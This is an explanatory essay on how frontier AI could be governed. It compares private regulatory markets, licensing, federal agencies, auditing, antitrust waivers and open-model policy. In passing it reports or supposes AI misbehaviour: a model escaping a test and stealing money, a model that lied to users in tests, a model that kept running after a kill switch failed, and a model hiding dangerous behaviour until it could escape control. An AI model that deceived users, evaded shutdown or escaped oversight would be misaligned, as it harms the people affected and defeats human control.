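*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. A certificate would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the victims could not normally sue the developer. They could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the model had escaped from a test and stolen the money itself.

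Ball expects a single government agency to attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, such as law and health care. He also expects it to be short of money and slow to adopt new technology. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties often support the controls, but the bureau has outdated computer systems and too little funding.

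Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. Their latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), would require companies to hire a licensed private regulator. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would compete to achieve it more cheaply. For frontier models, the outcome might be "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide which testing firms could provide that confidence. Hadfield and Clark hope this market would attract investment in tools for checking AI, which they do not expect public agencies to invent.

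Under either scheme, the government would still need its own experts to judge whether a private regulator's tests were any good. Hadfield and Clark accept this. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire able people, so government pay and hiring rules do not make this impossible. Private regulators may well develop tests faster, but officials who do not understand the tests will struggle to notice a bad one.

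Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits also has drawbacks. He notes that only about half the money from American injury suits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme pays victims from a fund, which Ball's outline lacks. In the boiler owner's inequality, *c* < *s* × *B*, the protection also lowers *s*, the developer's share of the loss. The public therefore gains only if the private regulator demands more care than the fear of lawsuits would have produced.

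### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

Ball would counter this danger by making a regulator's clients depend on each other. If the commission found that a regulator had ignored a client's failures, it could revoke the regulator's licence, and all of that regulator's clients would lose their protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. Nuclear plant owners were in a similar position, because each had to help pay for a large accident at any other plant.

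As an invented example, suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $20 million a year compared with a strict one, and losing the regulator's protection would cost the developer $500 million. The strict regulator is the better choice if the lenient one's yearly chance of losing its licence is at least 4 percentage points higher, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million.

Whether the risk is that high depends on the commission. If six developers were split equally among three regulators, revoking one licence would expose a third of the industry to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate to do it. If four of the six chose the same lenient regulator, revoking its licence would be even more disruptive, so choosing the most popular regulator could look safer than Ball intends. And if the loss of protection applied only to later misuse, a company could switch regulators and lose very little.

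In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, regulators are not supposed to compete on leniency, because all of them must achieve the outcome the government sets. This could work for car crashes, which happen often enough to measure each regulator's results. It is much harder for rare disasters, because a regulator that misses the target can easily have a clean record for years. Suppose the government accepts a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe among a regulator's clients, but one regulator's clients run a 5% chance. That regulator would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 95% for one that met the target.

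Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave high grades to risky mortgage investments, and the firms selling the investments paid for the grades. The agencies were protected from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them.

Governments have some ways to limit this kind of shopping. The 1852 steamboat act, for instance, stopped owners from taking a rejected boat straight to another board. Hadfield and Clark also want governments to test the regulators. An official could give several of them the same model with a hidden dangerous ability and see which ones find the ability. This test would expose a lax regulator before an accident, but it would cover only dangers that officials already know how to plant.

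A regulatory market also needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a type of AI. If six frontier developers were divided among five regulators, most regulators would have a single client and could not afford to lose it.

### Questions of value in AI standards

Hadfield and Clark argue that boiler rules raised few political questions, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. AI standards often cover matters people disagree about. Their example is a 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias, which sets out statistical measures of unfair treatment. Such measures can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply for a job are qualified, and an AI system accepts exactly those 80 people. It treats equally qualified people alike, but it accepts men at a higher rate. Courts and legislatures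 normally decide which kind of equality matters more, and they answer to the public in a way that a standards committee does not. Hadfield and Clark therefore do not think that opening the committees to more people would solve the problem.

The contrast between boilers and AI is overstated. People agreed that boilers should be safe, but not on how much owners should pay for safety. The ASME committee let owners keep old lap-seam boilers at reduced pressure, and the men who worked beside those boilers had no seat on the committee. Similarly, most people agree that an AI model should not help terrorists, but a stricter filter will also refuse more requests from legitimate biologists.

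Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that sets numerical limits for this trade-off. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Engineers can measure both rates, but someone has to decide which questions belong on each list, and Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

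Under regulatory markets, elected governments would make such choices by setting the outcomes. This is a good answer when the outcome is specific, but if a government asks only for "high confidence", the experts who interpret the phrase will make part of the political decision.

Foreign users have even less say. TechCentral, a South African news site, objects that Hassabis's proposed standards body would give African governments no voice in which models reach their countries. Hadfield and Clark would let each country license the regulators it trusts. But a small country might have little influence if a developer could do without its market.

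### Voluntary standards, a federal agency or independent auditors

Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation was an important first step but would not be enough, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, developers could not reliably prevent misuse after release, and the models could spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, compulsory reporting to regulators and a way to enforce the rules, possibly through licences. Hadfield was a co-author, as was Robert Trager, who later co-wrote the study of industry groups in aviation and nuclear power. Evidently, people can see a large role for private bodies and still think voluntary rules are too weak.

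Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The best recent evidence for his view is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in tests. But incentives do not guarantee competence. That same month, an automatic kill switch failed, and an AI model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate. Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator, argues that international financial standards worked because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them. He says the outcome is "only a suggestion" when compliance is voluntary, TechCentral reports.

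Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues for a stronger government role. He wants compulsory outside audits of models above a certain computing threshold. The audits would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Coin Insider. If an audit found an unacceptable risk, the government could stop the release or shut the model down (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026)). OpenAI's plan from the same month also includes an evaluator, but the company could release a model over the evaluator's objections (the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)).

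Amodei's model for an AI agency is the FAA, but the FAA also shows how such an agency can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work. Hadfield and Clark blame badly underfunded oversight. An agency with the power to block a product may still lack the staff to know when it should. Creating the agency could also be slow, since Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

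The law professor Stavros Gadinis raises a different objection in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. An official could therefore lose his job for blocking a favoured company's model or approving a disfavoured company's. Gadinis would prefer independent standards and auditors, as in accounting.

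International accounting standards began in 1973, when the profession's own bodies set up a committee to write them. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its full-time members had given up their positions at accounting firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards.

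This design would protect the rule-writers from both companies and politicians better than most AI proposals would. But the accountants reformed because the SEC put pressure on them, and companies follow the standards because governments require it. If the president controls every agency, he also controls the SEC. Accounting auditors also normally report after the financial year ends, while an AI auditor would often need to finish before a model is released.

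The White House can also block models without a new agency, as it did in June with export controls on two Anthropic models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that the government could use the same power against any company that became "inconvenient", TechCentral reports. A law might limit political interference if it set out the tests in advance, gave companies a right of appeal and restricted the use of export controls.

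### The antitrust dispute

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate a slower pace. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Fladgate attributes the phrase "moat digging" (building barriers against competitors) to Ferguson, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes it to the administration.

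Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, given how McDonnell & Miller used the boiler code against Hydrolevel. But a company that profits from a rule can still be right about the danger. In August, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the bigger competitive risks lay in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). Fierce competition is good for customers, but it also gives a developer a reason not to slow down alone.

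OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, did not think his company needed an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Several antitrust experts said existing law allows companies to coordinate to prevent catastrophes, and noted that the authorities had approved sharing cybersecurity information, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

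Some of this disagreement comes from treating different activities as one. Past antitrust cases suggest roughly these risks if companies act without a waiver:

| What the companies do together | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share details of cyberattacks and safety faults | Low |
| Write a common safety test | Moderate, depending on how fair the procedure is |
| Agree to delay training or releases | High, because customers get fewer or later products |
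| Refuse to sell a competitor's untested model | High if they control the main routes to customers |

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows why an agreed delay is risky under antitrust law. The society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because a group cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Lehane is therefore probably right about safety talks, and Amodei has good reason to want permission for a slowdown.

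The scope of the waiver matters too. Amodei asked for a "narrow" waiver covering certain safety conversations, but Law360 reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. A narrow waiver could expire after a year, ban discussion of prices and require the companies to publish minutes. These conditions would make a cartel easier to detect, though they would not remove the risk of one.

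### Smaller companies and open models

Aidan Gomez of Cohere sees the waiver as another attempt by large companies to write rules for their competitors. Even fair rules can favour large companies, because an audit costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue. A basic audit at $500,000 would cost a company with $5 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion 0.001%.

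Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would spare small organisations from testing only until they can build dangerous models. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $500 million to develop today would cost $5 million in two years. Ball warns that a fixed capability threshold would then apply to many small firms. Exempting firms based on size would avoid this burden but let small firms release equally capable models without a test.

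Open models, which anyone can download, are harder to fit into the scheme. Users can often remove the safeguards with little computing power, and the developer cannot monitor how they use the model. Ball argues that lawsuits over misuse would make developers of open models liable almost automatically, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers can always take more precautions. In 2025 he thought that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their extra risks, but that this could change.

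Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, goes further and argues that broad access makes AI more secure. Outsiders can find and fix faults in an open model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. A safety test for an open model would therefore have to include attempts to remove its safeguards, because a certificate for the original version would be little evidence that altered versions are safe.

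### How far the aviation and nuclear comparisons carry over

Simpson and colleagues used their study of aviation and nuclear power to make five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. They argue that voluntary programmes can reduce AI risks by using companies' own expertise and money without overburdening them. But airlines and nuclear plants ran their programmes under regulators that could ground an aircraft or shut a reactor. American AI developers do not yet face a regulator with a comparable legal duty to check their models.

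The small number of frontier developers helps because a few companies can watch each other closely. But AI developers sell to the same customers, whereas nuclear plant owners in the 1980s mostly served separate areas and had little to lose by sharing their methods. An accident at one AI company could bring business to the others, but it could also lead to strict laws for all of them, which would give them more of a shared interest in safety.

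International rivalry is another difference. A boiler explosion harmed people nearby, but an AI model released abroad can cause harm anywhere with an internet connection. Hadfield and Clark point out that the United States and China could each license regulators without agreeing on common standards. This arrangement would make trade easier, but American rules would not protect Americans from a dangerous model released elsewhere.

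Ball warns that one bad court ruling in an AI lawsuit could set American developers back in their competition with China, because "every month matters" in AI development. Safety standards could also cause delays, but their effect on the competition depends on what they delay. During a 30-day review before release, the developer loses a month of sales but can keep doing research and using the model internally. An agreed pause in training would slow the research.

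The most serious objection is that an AI failure could do irreversible harm. Boiler engineers learned from hundreds of explosions, each of which did only local damage. Nobody could improve AI standards this way if the first serious failure killed millions of people. Airlines partly address this problem by studying near misses, and the Hugging Face intrusion taught developers a good deal although nobody appears to have been hurt. But this works only if minor failures come first and resemble the major ones. A model that behaved well until it could escape its developer's control might give no such warning.

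### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, at least in principle. Others depend on what people want.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do private regulators find dangers sooner than agencies? | Facts | Testing both on models with planted faults |
| Would developers choose lenient regulators? | Facts | Public records of failed audits and of companies that switch |
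| Do open models help defenders more than attackers? | Facts | Counting the attacks and repairs that follow a release |
| Would a slowdown let Chinese developers catch up? | Facts | Independent estimates of the gap and of how much they copy |
| Who should bear the losses from misuse? | Values | A decision by a legislature |
| How much political control should rule-writers accept? | Values | A law on who appoints and removes them |

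The decision to delay a release involves both. If *D* is the cost of the delay, *p* is the chance that it prevents a disaster and *H* is the harm from that disaster, waiting is worthwhile when

*D* < *p* × *H*

If the delay costs $2 billion and the disaster $1 trillion (both invented figures), *p* has to exceed 0.2% for the delay to be worthwhile. One person may put *p* at 0.1% and another at 1%. They disagree about a fact, though one that is hard to establish. Two people who agree on *p* may still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against a certain delay to useful medical research. Better tests could bring estimates of *p* closer together, but could not settle that second disagreement.
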